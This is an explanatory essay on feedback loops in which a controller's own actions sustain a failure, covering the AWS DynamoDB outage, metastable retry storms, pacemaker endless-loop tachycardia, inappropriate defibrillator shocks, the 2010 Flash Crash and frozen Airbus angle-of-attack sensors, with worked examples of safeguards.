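AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes an outage that began with an out-of-date process model. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Several copies of a program keep DynamoDB's DNS entry current by applying a series of plans. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. Late on 19 October, one copy ran into unusual delays, and another copy applied a much newer plan in the meantime. The delayed copy then overwrote the newer plan with its own. The other copy then deleted old plans, including the one now in force, which left DynamoDB without an address. The automation could not repair the entry, so engineers repaired it by hand.

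| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB loses its DNS entry |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the entry, but the server-lease system collapses |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers start restarting the lease system |
| 5:28 a.m. | The lease system recovers |
| 5:30 a.m. | Load balancer connection errors begin |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects the health check failures |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers disable automatic failover |
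| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new machines at normal speed |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers re-enable automatic failover |

The lease system manages the physical servers on which AWS runs its customers' virtual machines. It holds a lease on each server and must renew it every few minutes by checking the server's state. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the database outage. Virtual machines already running on those servers were unaffected, but AWS does not start new ones on a server without a lease. Customers who tried to launch machines received "insufficient capacity" errors, even though the servers were there.

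When DynamoDB returned, the lease system tried to renew the whole fleet's leases. There were so many that attempts timed out, and the system queued new ones to replace them. This can stop all progress. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a manager completes 100 renewals a minute and an attempt expires after five minutes. If 5,000 attempts are waiting, the manager completes the first 500 in time, but every later attempt expires before the manager reaches it. The 500 renewed leases soon need renewing again, and those attempts join the end of the queue.

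AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managers, which emptied their queues. The system then recovered in a little over an hour.

The load-balancer failure had a different mechanism. After the leases recovered, the system that sent network settings to new virtual machines also had a backlog. The load balancer's health check system was bringing new machines into service before their settings had fully arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancer's nodes and the servers behind them were healthy. The results alternated between failure and success, so the health check system repeatedly removed healthy nodes and servers from DNS and put them back.

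The alternating results also increased the load on the health check system, which slowed down. The delayed checks triggered automatic failover between zones, which removed still more capacity, and applications without enough left suffered connection errors. A fault in the monitoring equipment had led the automation to treat working zones as failed.

According to AWS, disabling failover restored the healthy capacity and ended the errors. This happened an hour before network settings were again reaching new machines at normal speed, which is good evidence that the automatic removals were causing much of the harm. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the backlog may already have been shrinking and AWS does not say how much capacity failover removed. Disabling failover also meant that, for four and a half hours, the load balancers had no automatic protection against a real zone failure.

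From 7:04 a.m., the false health checks also led to the termination of machines behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. Lambda ran short of capacity because AWS was still having trouble launching machines. Expired credentials triggered a similar problem in Redshift, a data analysis service. Its automation tried to replace the machines whose credentials had expired, but the replacements could not start, and the affected databases remained unavailable. The last of them recovered at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October. In both services, replacing machines would have been a reasonable remedy if new ones had been available.

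AWS plans to add a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. This restricts the automation that acts on the checks but does not make the checks more accurate. AWS also promised to test the lease system's recovery procedure and to limit incoming work to the system that sends out network settings, based on the length of that system's queue.

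### Failures that outlast their trigger

The lease system remained broken after the database had recovered. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name metastable failure for a breakdown that sustains itself after its trigger has ended. Brooker (2021) recommended the paper but thought it overstated the idea's novelty, because control engineers and others already knew such problems well.

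Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. They concluded that metastable failures had caused at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade. These figures don't measure how common such failures are overall, because companies mainly publish reports on severe incidents. The reports were also often vague, and the researchers had to use judgement to classify them.

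Their account explains metastable failures as overload. A trigger either increases the load or reduces the system's capacity, and a sustaining effect then keeps the system overloaded, also by adding load or reducing capacity. Efficient systems are often vulnerable to this. In one of their examples, a database can answer 300 requests a second. A cache of common answers handles 90% of requests, so the operator accepts 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle.

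### How retries keep a server overloaded

Retries sustained more than half of the failures that Huang and colleagues studied. A retry repeats a request after a timeout. If the network lost the first message or one server briefly failed, a second attempt will probably succeed. But if the server was overloaded, the retry adds to the load. The Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because each client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success.

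Retries multiply when services call other services. If a request passes through five layers and each layer tries three times, the load on the database at the bottom can rise by a factor of 243 (3⁵). Amazon usually retries in only one layer and limits the number of attempts. Its programs also wait longer after each failure (exponential backoff) and add a random delay (jitter) so that clients don't all retry at the same moment.

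Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulate a simple retry storm, in which retries keep a server overloaded. The server can process 35 requests per time step. Clients normally send 30 new requests per step and automatically resend each unanswered request every four steps until it is answered.

The server's spare capacity determines how many overdue requests it can tolerate. If D requests are overdue and each is repeated every four steps, they add an average of D/4 requests per step. The total load is then 30 + D/4, which exceeds the server's capacity of 35 when D is greater than 20. With 12 overdue requests, the load is 33 and the server can catch up, but with 40, the load is 40 and the queue grows by 5 per step.

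The paper uses the same threshold. Its formula is (s − r) × T, where s is the server's capacity, r the normal demand and T the retry interval, so the threshold is (35 − 30) × 4 = 20. The paper applies this threshold to all pending requests and does not give the derivation. Only overdue requests matter for the calculation above, because a request answered within four steps never causes a retry.

In this model the queue has no size limit and the server handles requests in order of arrival, so the original request is always ahead of its copies. Every retry is therefore based on a misdiagnosis, because the original is still in the queue. Once the queue holds 140 requests, or four steps of work, a new request waits long enough for the client software to send it again. Traffic then rises from the normal 30 requests per step to about 60. Half of the server's work goes to duplicates, so it answers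 17 or 18 new requests per step while 30 arrive. The wait grows, the software sends a third copy of each request, and the useful share of the work falls to about a third.

In the simulation, a modest surge in demand caused only a brief disruption, but a larger one caused a runaway, in which the backlog kept growing even after demand had returned to 30. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier and even simpler model, in which a burst of 8 requests cleared but a burst of 10 never did. After the larger burst, the server handled three requests in each round while three retries arrived, so the queue stayed full even if clients sent nothing new.

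### Stabilizing parts that destabilize one another

In the 2026 model, the server works through its queue and the retry software makes sure that clients get their answers, both of which are sensible. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that metastable failures arise from combinations like this, in which every part would stabilize if the others behaved well.

The analysis assigns each part a number that measures its distance from a good state. The server's number is the amount by which its queue exceeds 35, and the retry software's is the number of pending requests above the threshold of 20. A part's actions never increase its own number, but they can increase its neighbour's number or keep it from falling. Retries lengthen the server's queue. When the server answers duplicate requests, its acknowledgements don't reduce the number still pending, because it has already answered those requests.

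The paper calls a closed chain of such harmful influences a metastable fault. It proves that a system that fits these definitions can have a metastable failure only if it has such a fault. A system with the fault may still recover if its helpful actions come first for long enough. The retry storm can be stopped without a faster server or fewer customers. The server could keep new requests in a separate queue and handle them before the retries. Clients would then get answers faster than they sent new requests, and the retries would eventually stop. Exponential backoff also works, but it makes waits longer.

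An incident at a large gaming platform involved a different symptom. The platform's cluster manager is a program designed to keep enough servers, called workers, active. Each active worker regularly sends it a short message called a heartbeat. If a worker's heartbeats stop, the manager treats the worker as crashed, commands it to sleep and wakes an idle one.

After several workers really did crash, the others took on their load. Some became too busy to send heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep as well. Workers went to sleep quickly but took longer to wake, so even fewer were left to carry the load until replacements woke up. The replacements were then overloaded too and missed their own heartbeats. The number of active workers kept rising and falling, even after the crashed machines had recovered.

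Farahbakhsh and colleagues derive a two-part rule for such systems. Disruptive actions should be tentative, so that they lapse if they are unnecessary, and the system should defer them until the helpful actions have restored stability. Their redesigned cluster manager wakes a replacement immediately but delays putting the silent worker to sleep. The delay must exceed the time needed to wake a worker plus the heartbeat timeout. If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds before it sends the sleep command. If there is no idle worker to wake, it leaves the silent one active and keeps looking for a replacement.

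Waiting does little harm if the worker has crashed, since it is doing nothing. It would do more harm if the worker were still running and returning wrong answers. The proof that the new manager recovers also depends on simplifying assumptions, such as reliable messages between the manager and the workers and an overload that ends as soon as enough workers are active. The researchers tested a model of the incident, not the platform itself.

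The paper criticizes the overload account for concentrating on symptoms. Permanently high load does not fully explain the cluster manager's swings, and reducing the load is not the only remedy for a retry storm. The paper also cites an incident in which an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat. A temperature controller put the server to sleep, the load balancer classified it as idle and sent it more work, and the extra work kept it hot. The two controllers were linked through temperature, which software designers rarely model. Such chains are difficult to find in advance, so the paper favors rules about the order of actions that work even if nobody has found the fault.

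Huang and colleagues have broader evidence than the newer theory, and the overload they describe was present in most of the incidents they found. The newer theory explains why overload persists and suggests ways to fix it while still serving all customers, but it is based on three modelled cases.

### How long recovery takes

A system in a metastable failure may still recover by itself. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom have ties to AWS, study a server that can handle an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. In one simulation, demand rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. The queue was still full 600 seconds later.

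Their mathematical model includes random variation in arrivals and processing times. They prove that even a full queue eventually empties in this model, although it may take extremely long. A stable system always tends to return to a short queue, and an unstable one always tends toward a full queue. A metastable system can do either, depending on its present state. In the example, the queue tends to grow once it exceeds about 65 requests, because so many requests time out.

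Farahbakhsh and colleagues, by contrast, define a metastable failure as one that never ends under normal conditions. The two results don't conflict, because the models differ. The 2026 retry storm has unlimited retries and no random lull that might let the server catch up. The difference may not matter much to an operator, because even a system that eventually settles can take months to do so. Alvaro and colleagues calculated that a two-server example based on an industrial service would take about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, to reach its long-run behaviour.

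Recovery is much faster if operators reduce the load. When the researchers cut arrivals in the first example from 9.5 to 8 requests a second, the queue emptied quickly. Operators had directly reduced the load in more than 55% of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied, and AWS's engineers did the same for the lease system. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulators and test services to predict when a system is vulnerable, so that engineers can change its settings before it fails.

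Metastability makes diagnosis harder during an incident. An engineer or an AI agent may find and repair the trigger, see no improvement, and conclude that the diagnosis was wrong. In the October outage, repairing the database's DNS entry was the right fix, but new machines failed to launch for another three hours.

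## Controllers that mistake their own effects for the problem: pacemakers and trading programs

In a retry storm, much of the traffic that keeps a server overloaded comes from software waiting for the server's answer. A single controller can create a similar loop when its action produces the signal that triggers its next action. Such a signal can be called "self-caused evidence". Every reading may be accurate, but the controller's process model omits its own contribution, so the whole signal is treated as coming from outside.

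The result depends on how many further actions each action triggers on average. If the average is below one, the sequence dies out, and if it is above one, the sequence grows. At exactly one, the sequence repeats at a constant rate until something interrupts it, which can take hours in a pacemaker that is working correctly.

### A pacemaker that follows its own beats

A normal heartbeat starts in the upper chambers of the heart, the atria, and the electrical signal passes down to the lower chambers, the ventricles. In some patients the signal doesn't get through. A dual-chamber pacemaker for these patients has one wire in an atrium and another in a ventricle. When it senses an atrial beat, it waits for a set delay and then stimulates ("paces") the ventricles. The ventricles therefore speed up with the atria when the patient climbs stairs, up to a limit called the maximum tracking rate.

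The signal can also travel backward, from the ventricles to the atria. Tsunomori, Imamura and colleagues (2026), in *Device‐Specific Responses to Pacemaker‐Mediated Arrhythmia in Patients With Prolonged Ventriculoatrial Conduction*, cite research that found consistent backward conduction in 47% of patients who needed a pacemaker, including 14% of those whose forward path was completely blocked. The backward trip took 235 milliseconds on average. With a delay of 150 ms in the device and a backward trip of 300 ms, a loop can arise like this:

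1. A premature beat starts in the ventricles.
2. Its signal travels backward and makes the atria contract 300 ms later.
3. The pacemaker senses this contraction and treats it as a natural atrial beat.
4. After its 150 ms delay, it paces the ventricles.
5. The paced beat travels backward too, and the sequence continues from step 2.

Each circuit takes 450 ms, so the heart beats about 133 times a minute (60,000 ÷ 450), even if the patient is sitting still. The loop can't exceed the maximum tracking rate, according to *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*. If that limit were 120 beats a minute, the pacemaker would lengthen its delay to 200 ms, slowing the loop to that rate.

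Cardiologists call this fast heart rhythm pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, or endless loop tachycardia. Like a metastable failure, it outlasts its trigger, a single beat. It can cause palpitations, dizziness or fainting, and it can make heart failure worse.

### The blind period

The simplest defence is to make the pacemaker ignore atrial signals for a while after each ventricular beat. If this period is longer than the signal's backward trip, the pacemaker does not respond when the signal returns. In the example, 350 ms would be enough.

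A longer blind period also makes the pacemaker miss natural beats. With a delay of 150 ms followed by a blind period of 350 ms, it misses some atrial beats when they come less than 500 ms apart, or faster than 120 a minute. This is a nuisance for patients who exercise.

A long blind period has a second drawback when the device also paces the atria. An atrium that has just contracted because of a backward signal cannot contract again immediately, so a pacing pulse at that moment has no effect. By the time the pacemaker has waited and paced the ventricles, the atrium has recovered, and the new beat can travel backward again. Tsunomori and colleagues list a long blind period among the causes of this separate repeating fault.

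### Changing the pacing to see whether the rhythm follows

A fixed blind period does not suit every patient, so manufacturers add software that tries to recognize the loop. The loop is hard to recognize because exercise can produce identical readings. If a patient's atria beat naturally every 450 ms and the pacemaker responds after 150 ms, the next atrial beat always comes 300 ms after the paced beat, as it does in the loop. Observing for longer doesn't help if the exercise is steady.

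The pacemaker can distinguish the loop from a natural rhythm by lengthening its delay from 150 to 200 ms for one beat. In the loop, the next atrial beat comes 50 ms late because the pacing causes it, whereas the timing of a natural rhythm does not change.

| | Time since the previous atrial beat | Time since the paced beat |
|---|---|---|
| Either rhythm, before the test | 450 ms | 300 ms |
| Loop, during the test | 500 ms | 300 ms |
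| Natural rhythm, during the test | 450 ms | 250 ms |

ECG Made Simple's *Case 3* shows a real recording of this kind from an 82-year-old man. His pacemaker delayed one ventricular beat by 50 ms, and the interval between atrial beats rose from about 500 ms to 547 ms, so the pacing was driving the rhythm. A patient is unlikely to notice one beat that comes 50 ms late. The captain of the 737 MAX from Denpasar ran a similar but far riskier test when he reconnected the stabilizer motor.

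Tsunomori and colleagues tested pacemakers from five manufacturers, three of which (Abbott, BIOTRONIK and MicroPort) use this check. Their devices look for eight beats with a steady interval between the paced beat and the atrial one, then change the delay and measure again. If the interval stays the same, the device either withholds a ventricular beat or extends the blind period. Interrupting the loop once is enough to end it because the loop depends on every beat.

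Boston Scientific's software extends the blind period to 500 ms after 16 consecutive paced beats at the maximum tracking rate, if the backward intervals are nearly constant (within 32 ms). It does not vary the delay. *Accuracy of the pacemaker-mediated tachycardia algorithm in Boston Scientific devices* (Strik, Frontera and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 784 episodes, from 118 patients, that this software had labelled as the loop. The label was wrong in 66% of episodes among patients with a permanently blocked forward path, and in 74% among patients whose devices pace both ventricles to treat heart failure. In the mislabelled episodes, the patients' hearts were simply beating fast, typically during exercise.

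The labels were right 80% of the time in a third group, whose devices had an automatic function that avoids unnecessary ventricular pacing. But that function lengthens the delay between the chambers, which directly led to 69% of the genuine loops.

The wrong labels did some harm. Each made the pacemaker ignore natural beats just when the patient needed a fast heart rate. Six patients lost the coordinated pacing of both ventricles for a sustained period, and in one the intervention may have set off a dangerous ventricular rhythm. A separate review, *Validation of device algorithm to differentiate pacemaker-mediated tachycardia*, reclassified 92 of 119 stored episodes, or 77%, as natural or atrial rhythms that the device was only following. In most of those 92, the sequence of beats after the device extended its blind period pointed to the misdiagnosis, but the device did not use this information.

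Neither review could count the loops that devices missed, because both started from episodes that the devices had labelled. *Mapping and Ablation of Retrograde Conduction During a Nearly Incessant Pacemaker-mediated Tachycardia* describes a loop that a device missed. A 60-year-old man with a Boston Scientific pacemaker came to an emergency room with a heart rate of about 135. He had already had many hours-long episodes, and the strain was causing heart failure. His doctors had set the maximum tracking rate at 160 because his atria exceeded 150 beats a minute during exertion. The loop never reached 160, so the software never recorded it. When the doctors temporarily stopped the pacemaker from responding to the atria, the fast rhythm ended.

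Tsunomori and colleagues tested for missed loops by connecting the five pacemakers to a heart simulator with unusually slow backward conduction. When backward conduction took 450 ms, the Abbott, BIOTRONIK and MicroPort devices detected and stopped the loop, the first two with adjusted settings. Boston Scientific's could detect it only with the maximum tracking rate lowered to 95 beats per minute, and Medtronic's could not detect it because its software checks only for backward conduction shorter than 400 ms. At 550 ms, only Abbott's device could stop the loop, and only after the researchers shortened its delay to make the loop run faster. Boston Scientific's could detect the loop with the maximum tracking rate lowered to 80, but could not stop it because its 500 ms blind period ended before the signal returned.

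These were extreme conditions. The longest backward trip in one group of 250 patients was 440 ms, although a case report describes one of 520 ms. The bench test also didn't measure false alarms during exercise. Strik and colleagues' results are a good reason to want the timing test, but they don't measure its accuracy in patients whose pacemakers use it.

### Shocks for a broken wire

An implantable defibrillator uses bursts of rapid pacing or an electric shock to treat heart rhythms that can kill within minutes. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, it recognizes these rhythms mainly by the ventricular rate. A broken lead, the wire that connects the device to the heart, can produce electrical noise that the device counts as very fast heartbeats. A shock can't mend the wire, so the noise may continue and the device may shock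 again.

The break causes the noise with or without shocks, so the noise is not self-caused evidence. The failure is closer to drift, because the reading doesn't respond to the action. The software still makes a related error by treating the continuing signal as proof that the last shock failed. For a real lethal rhythm, that inference is correct and another shock is the right treatment.

*Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks* followed 94 patients with failed leads. Nineteen (20%) received inappropriate shocks, averaging 9.3 each. Some devices could raise an alert about a faulty lead, through their own software or remote monitoring. Of the patients with such an alert, 9% received inappropriate shocks, compared with 27% of those without. The affected patients averaged 1.0 shock with an alert and 11.0 without. The study was small and retrospective, and only three patients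 in the alert group received shocks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Defibrillators also stop after a set number of shocks in one episode, usually between five and eight depending on the model. The count restarts with each new episode, so the cap does not limit the total. *A Case of 25 Inappropriate Automatic Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Shocks* reports a patient who received 25 shocks, far more than one episode would allow, and 22 bouts of rapid pacing.

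Broken leads account for only a small share of inappropriate shocks. The same case report gives a fracture rate of 0.58% a year, while about 18% of patients receive an inappropriate shock within five years. Most of these shocks are responses to fast rhythms that start in the atria. In a study of 1,570 inappropriate shocks, noise and other false signals caused 8.5%, and lead and connector problems caused about a quarter of that 8.5%. The proportions depend on the device's design. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* covers a newer type whose lead lies outside the heart and blood vessels. An estimated 7.1% of patients received an inappropriate shock within a year, and signals from outside the heart caused 40.5% of the episodes.

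Patients who received five or more inappropriate shocks had 3.7 times the death rate of others, according to research cited in the case report. Sicker patients may be more likely to receive such shocks, so this does not prove that the shocks caused the deaths.

### The selling program of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all in the next fifteen. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) notes that no economic news explained the fall. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 within four minutes.

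The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. The official account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was then worth about $50,000. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish.

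High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They rarely hold much for long, so they soon resold them, often to each other, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. Each resale added to the trading volume, and the program responded by sending more sell orders, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. Part of the volume it was reacting to therefore came from its own sales.

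The strength of this feedback depends on how often contracts are resold. Suppose other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands h times within a minute, counting the program's own sale. If the program sold S contracts in the last minute, it sells 0.09 × (10,000 + hS) in the next. With no reselling (h = 1), its sales settle at about 990 a minute, compared with about 1,640 if h is 5 and 9,000 if h is 10. Above h = 11.1, each contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one more in the next minute, so its sales grow without limit.

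*Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process (2013)* models how the reselling passes between the futures and stock markets. Intermediaries keep a fraction q of what they buy and resell the rest. The selling returns to the futures market after two resales, so each round trip brings back (1 − q)² of the volume that entered it. If intermediaries keep a fifth, 64% of the original volume returns after the first round trip and 41% after the second.

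The selling program misread market conditions because it used volume to judge how much the market could absorb, and that measure failed when much of the volume consisted of the same contracts changing hands. The program did not diagnose a fault. It sold more because the market seemed able to take more, so this was not escalation in the usual sense. The case belongs here because its feedback has the same form as the pacemaker's.

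By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and outstanding buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The last part of the fall involved another loop. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price drops to a set level, so each sale can lower the price enough to set off the next. Durkin, the chief operating officer of CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, said in a 2011 speech, *Flash Crash Conference*, that stop orders for about 400 contracts moved the price by 6 points in 5 milliseconds.

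This set off an automatic safeguard at 2:45:28 that stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction set a new starting price. The market reopened slightly higher and rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

### How much the program explains

CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on the selling program as soon as the official report came out. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and the program made less than 5% of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The seller, Waddell & Reed, said the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

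These small shares do not rule out the feedback. The program was designed to trade about 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume would fall whenever volume rose quickly. The whole day's volume is also a poor basis for comparison when the crisis lasted only minutes.

CME Group's better argument is that the program sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. The official figures support this, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45. The sale took about twenty minutes, so the program sold roughly 2,600 contracts a minute during the fall and about 6,000 a minute afterwards. Heavy selling alone clearly did not determine the direction of prices, which weakens any account that blames only the program. But the regulators also blamed the shortage of buyers, who returned after the pause.

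Researchers disagree even about how the program traded. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes (2012)* reports that Nanex, a market data company, concluded that the program never accepted other traders' offers and only waited for buyers to accept its own. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the seller's own data and found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

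Yueshen doubts that anyone understands the cause. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, he writes that prices for the same shares had already diverged between exchanges before the crash, because the traders who normally keep them aligned had stopped doing so. That left sellers in each market with fewer buyers. He regards the mutual fund company as a victim, and estimates that trading in the disconnected market cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

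Kirilenko and colleagues support the official account on one important point, that high-frequency traders and other intermediaries could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts, because they never held more than 6,000 between them. The high-frequency traders also followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before it, which suggests their ordinary behaviour was enough to feed the loop. The study and the official account are not fully independent, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of the study.

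Aldrich and colleagues worked from the complete record of orders and also found the official explanation consistent with the data. The US government had accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of placing large orders he meant to cancel, but they thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. They were less sure that the five-second pause ended it. Reports of share trades had been arriving later and later since the crash began. Shortly after the pause, the lag reached 90 seconds and the reporting system began to label them as delayed. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. The pause stopped every E-mini trader at once, so unlike a pacemaker's test beat, it could not show whose trades had been driving the fall.

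## Design features that stop a misdiagnosis from escalating

A defibrillator with a broken lead may shock the patient again because the noise that triggered the first shock continues. But a shock that changes nothing is also evidence that the heart never needed one. When a correction fails, the remedy may need another try or the diagnosis may be wrong, and a controller escalates if its design allows only for the first possibility.

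### What a failed fix reveals about the diagnosis

Suppose a diagnosis is 90% likely to be right. The matching fix works 80% of the time if the diagnosis is right, and 10% of the time if it is wrong, because some trouble clears up by itself. Out of 1,000 such cases, these would remain unsolved after each attempt:

| Failed attempts | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong | Confidence in the diagnosis |
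|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 | 180 | 90 | 67% |
| 2 | 36 | 81 | 31% |
| 3 | 7 | 73 | 9% |

After two failures the diagnosis is more likely wrong than right, and a third attempt mostly repeats a mistake.

The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, so each has the same chance of working whatever happened before. If a cut cable keeps every command from reaching the machine, all three attempts fail. The second and third failures then add no information, and confidence stays at 67%.

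A failure does justify a stronger action when the diagnosis was right but the first action was too weak. The best sign of this is a partial response in the expected direction. For example, if a heater runs for ten minutes in a very cold room and warms it by one degree instead of the intended three, more heat is the right response. If the thermometer has not moved at all, the heater or the thermometer may be broken, and more heat may be dangerous.

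### When acting is worth the risk

Whether to act depends on the possible harms as well as on confidence in the diagnosis. An action is worth taking if the probability that the diagnosis is right, multiplied by the harm the action would then prevent, exceeds the probability that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm the action would then cause. Both harms are measured against doing nothing, and the harm prevented is an average that includes cases where the right fix fails.

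If a correct action averts a harm of 10 and a mistaken one causes a harm of 100, the controller needs a confidence of 100/110, or about 91%, to justify acting. The 90% diagnosis is just below that threshold even before the first attempt, because acting on it would avert an average harm of 9 and cause an average harm of 10. After one failure, another attempt would avert 6.7 on average and cause 33.

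If the harms are swapped, the controller needs only 9.1% confidence to try again. It should do so after the first and second failures but not after the third, which lowers its confidence to 9.0%.

Few of the controllers in the incidents above calculated such a probability, but engineers can still build the same caution into a design by making a wrong diagnosis less likely or by reducing the harm it can do.

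### Four safeguards in the simple loop

The table compares the safeguards in the simple loop, where a controller corrects half of each reading. It gives the system's true deviation after ten steps. The last column shows how much each safeguard impairs the correction of a real deviation of 4 when nothing is broken.

| Safeguard | Biased sensor (offset) | Stuck sensor (drift) | Reversed action (runaway) | Real deviation of 4 |
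|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | −10 | 57.7 | 0.004 |
| Stop if a second, accurate sensor differs by more than 1 | 0 | 0 | 57.7 | 0.004 |
| Limit total movement to 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stop after three actions | −1.75 | −3 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Stop if an action lacks its predicted effect | −2.0 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.004 |

The second sensor catches both the stuck sensor and the biased one, but not the reversed action, because both sensors correctly report the growing deviation. Checking the effect of each action catches the stuck sensor and the reversed action after one step, but misses the biased sensor, whose reading falls exactly as predicted. Each check therefore catches the fault that the other misses. The limits on movement and repetition reduce the effects of all the faults to some extent without identifying any of them, but they also leave part of a real problem uncorrected.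 Real sensors are noisy, so the two checks would also cause some false alarms.

### Voting and the frozen Airbus sensors

The design feature in the second row of the table depends on the second sensor being right when the first is wrong. Suppose each of three sensors fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two fail together on about three flights in a million. But if ice or a careless wash disables two at once on one flight in 10,000, double failures become more than 30 times as common. Two Airbus aircraft had double failures of this kind.

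An interim report by Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU (2015), describes Lufthansa 1829, an A321 that left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. About eight minutes after take-off, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes froze, and the computers kept calculating an angle of about 4.5 degrees from them. The flight control computers compared each of the three values with their average and rejected any that differed too much from it. As long as the first two values passed this test, the computers used only those.

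To prevent stalls, the A321's software lowers the nose when the measured angle of attack passes a threshold. The sidestick can then select only angles between that threshold and a slightly higher maximum. Both limits fall as the aircraft flies faster. Just before 8:04 a.m. the threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading, although the aircraft was nowhere near a stall. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the nose dropped. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute.

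The descent also raised the aircraft's speed, which lowered both limits further. If the maximum had fallen below the frozen reading, even pulling fully back could not have stopped the nose from dropping. Airbus warned airlines of this danger a month after the flight. The commander on this flight pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing 4,000 feet.

The third sensor worked throughout. Its reading changed as the aircraft manoeuvred, which showed it was healthy, but about a minute after the nose first dropped, the computers rejected it because it differed from the two frozen readings. This rejection didn't cause the dive, because the computers were already controlling the aircraft from the other two sensors, but it did mislead people. An onboard maintenance message identified the third sensor, and the airline's technicians, answering the crew by text message, suggested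 switching off the unit connected to it if necessary. The crew tried this, but nothing changed.

After reviewing the readings, the technicians wrote at 8:52 that the first two sensors might be frozen. Seven minutes later, the crew switched off one of those two units. The computers fell back to a mode without this stall protection, and the pilots no longer had to hold the stick back. The crew had needed 48 minutes and help from the ground to reach the correct diagnosis.

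Six years earlier, the same kind of failure had kept the protection from acting. David and Sartorius, who both took part in the French investigation, describe it in *Hands across the sea* (2011). On 27 November 2008, an A320 was making a check flight near Perpignan before a German airline returned it to Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water inside two of the sensors froze during the cruise and blocked them at almost the same angle.

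The crew then slowed the aircraft to demonstrate the stall protection. They began at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual for such checks requires at least 10,000, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The true angle of attack rose toward a stall, but the two frozen sensors still indicated the angle of level cruise, so the protection never activated. The third sensor set off a stall warning at 99 knots. The crew lost control, and all seven people on board died.

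The computers gave no warning of the blockage because the two values agreed, but a less direct comparison did detect it. Albright (2016), quoting the French findings, explains that one computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The results differed, and a display showed a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it. Two different ways of measuring are less likely to share a fault than two copies of the same sensor, though a disagreement between them is harder to interpret.

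Software can also check for a vane that has stopped moving, since the angle of attack rarely stays constant for long. Regulators ordered better detection of blocked sensors, and the FAA specified that the new software must detect several blockages at once. The version that the FAA (2019) later required cost up to $8,225 per aircraft, or about $10 million for the American fleet. Better detection matters most when no healthy sensor remains. According to an earlier FAA order, all the angle-of-attack sensors on another Airbus blocked during a climb, and the protection activated.

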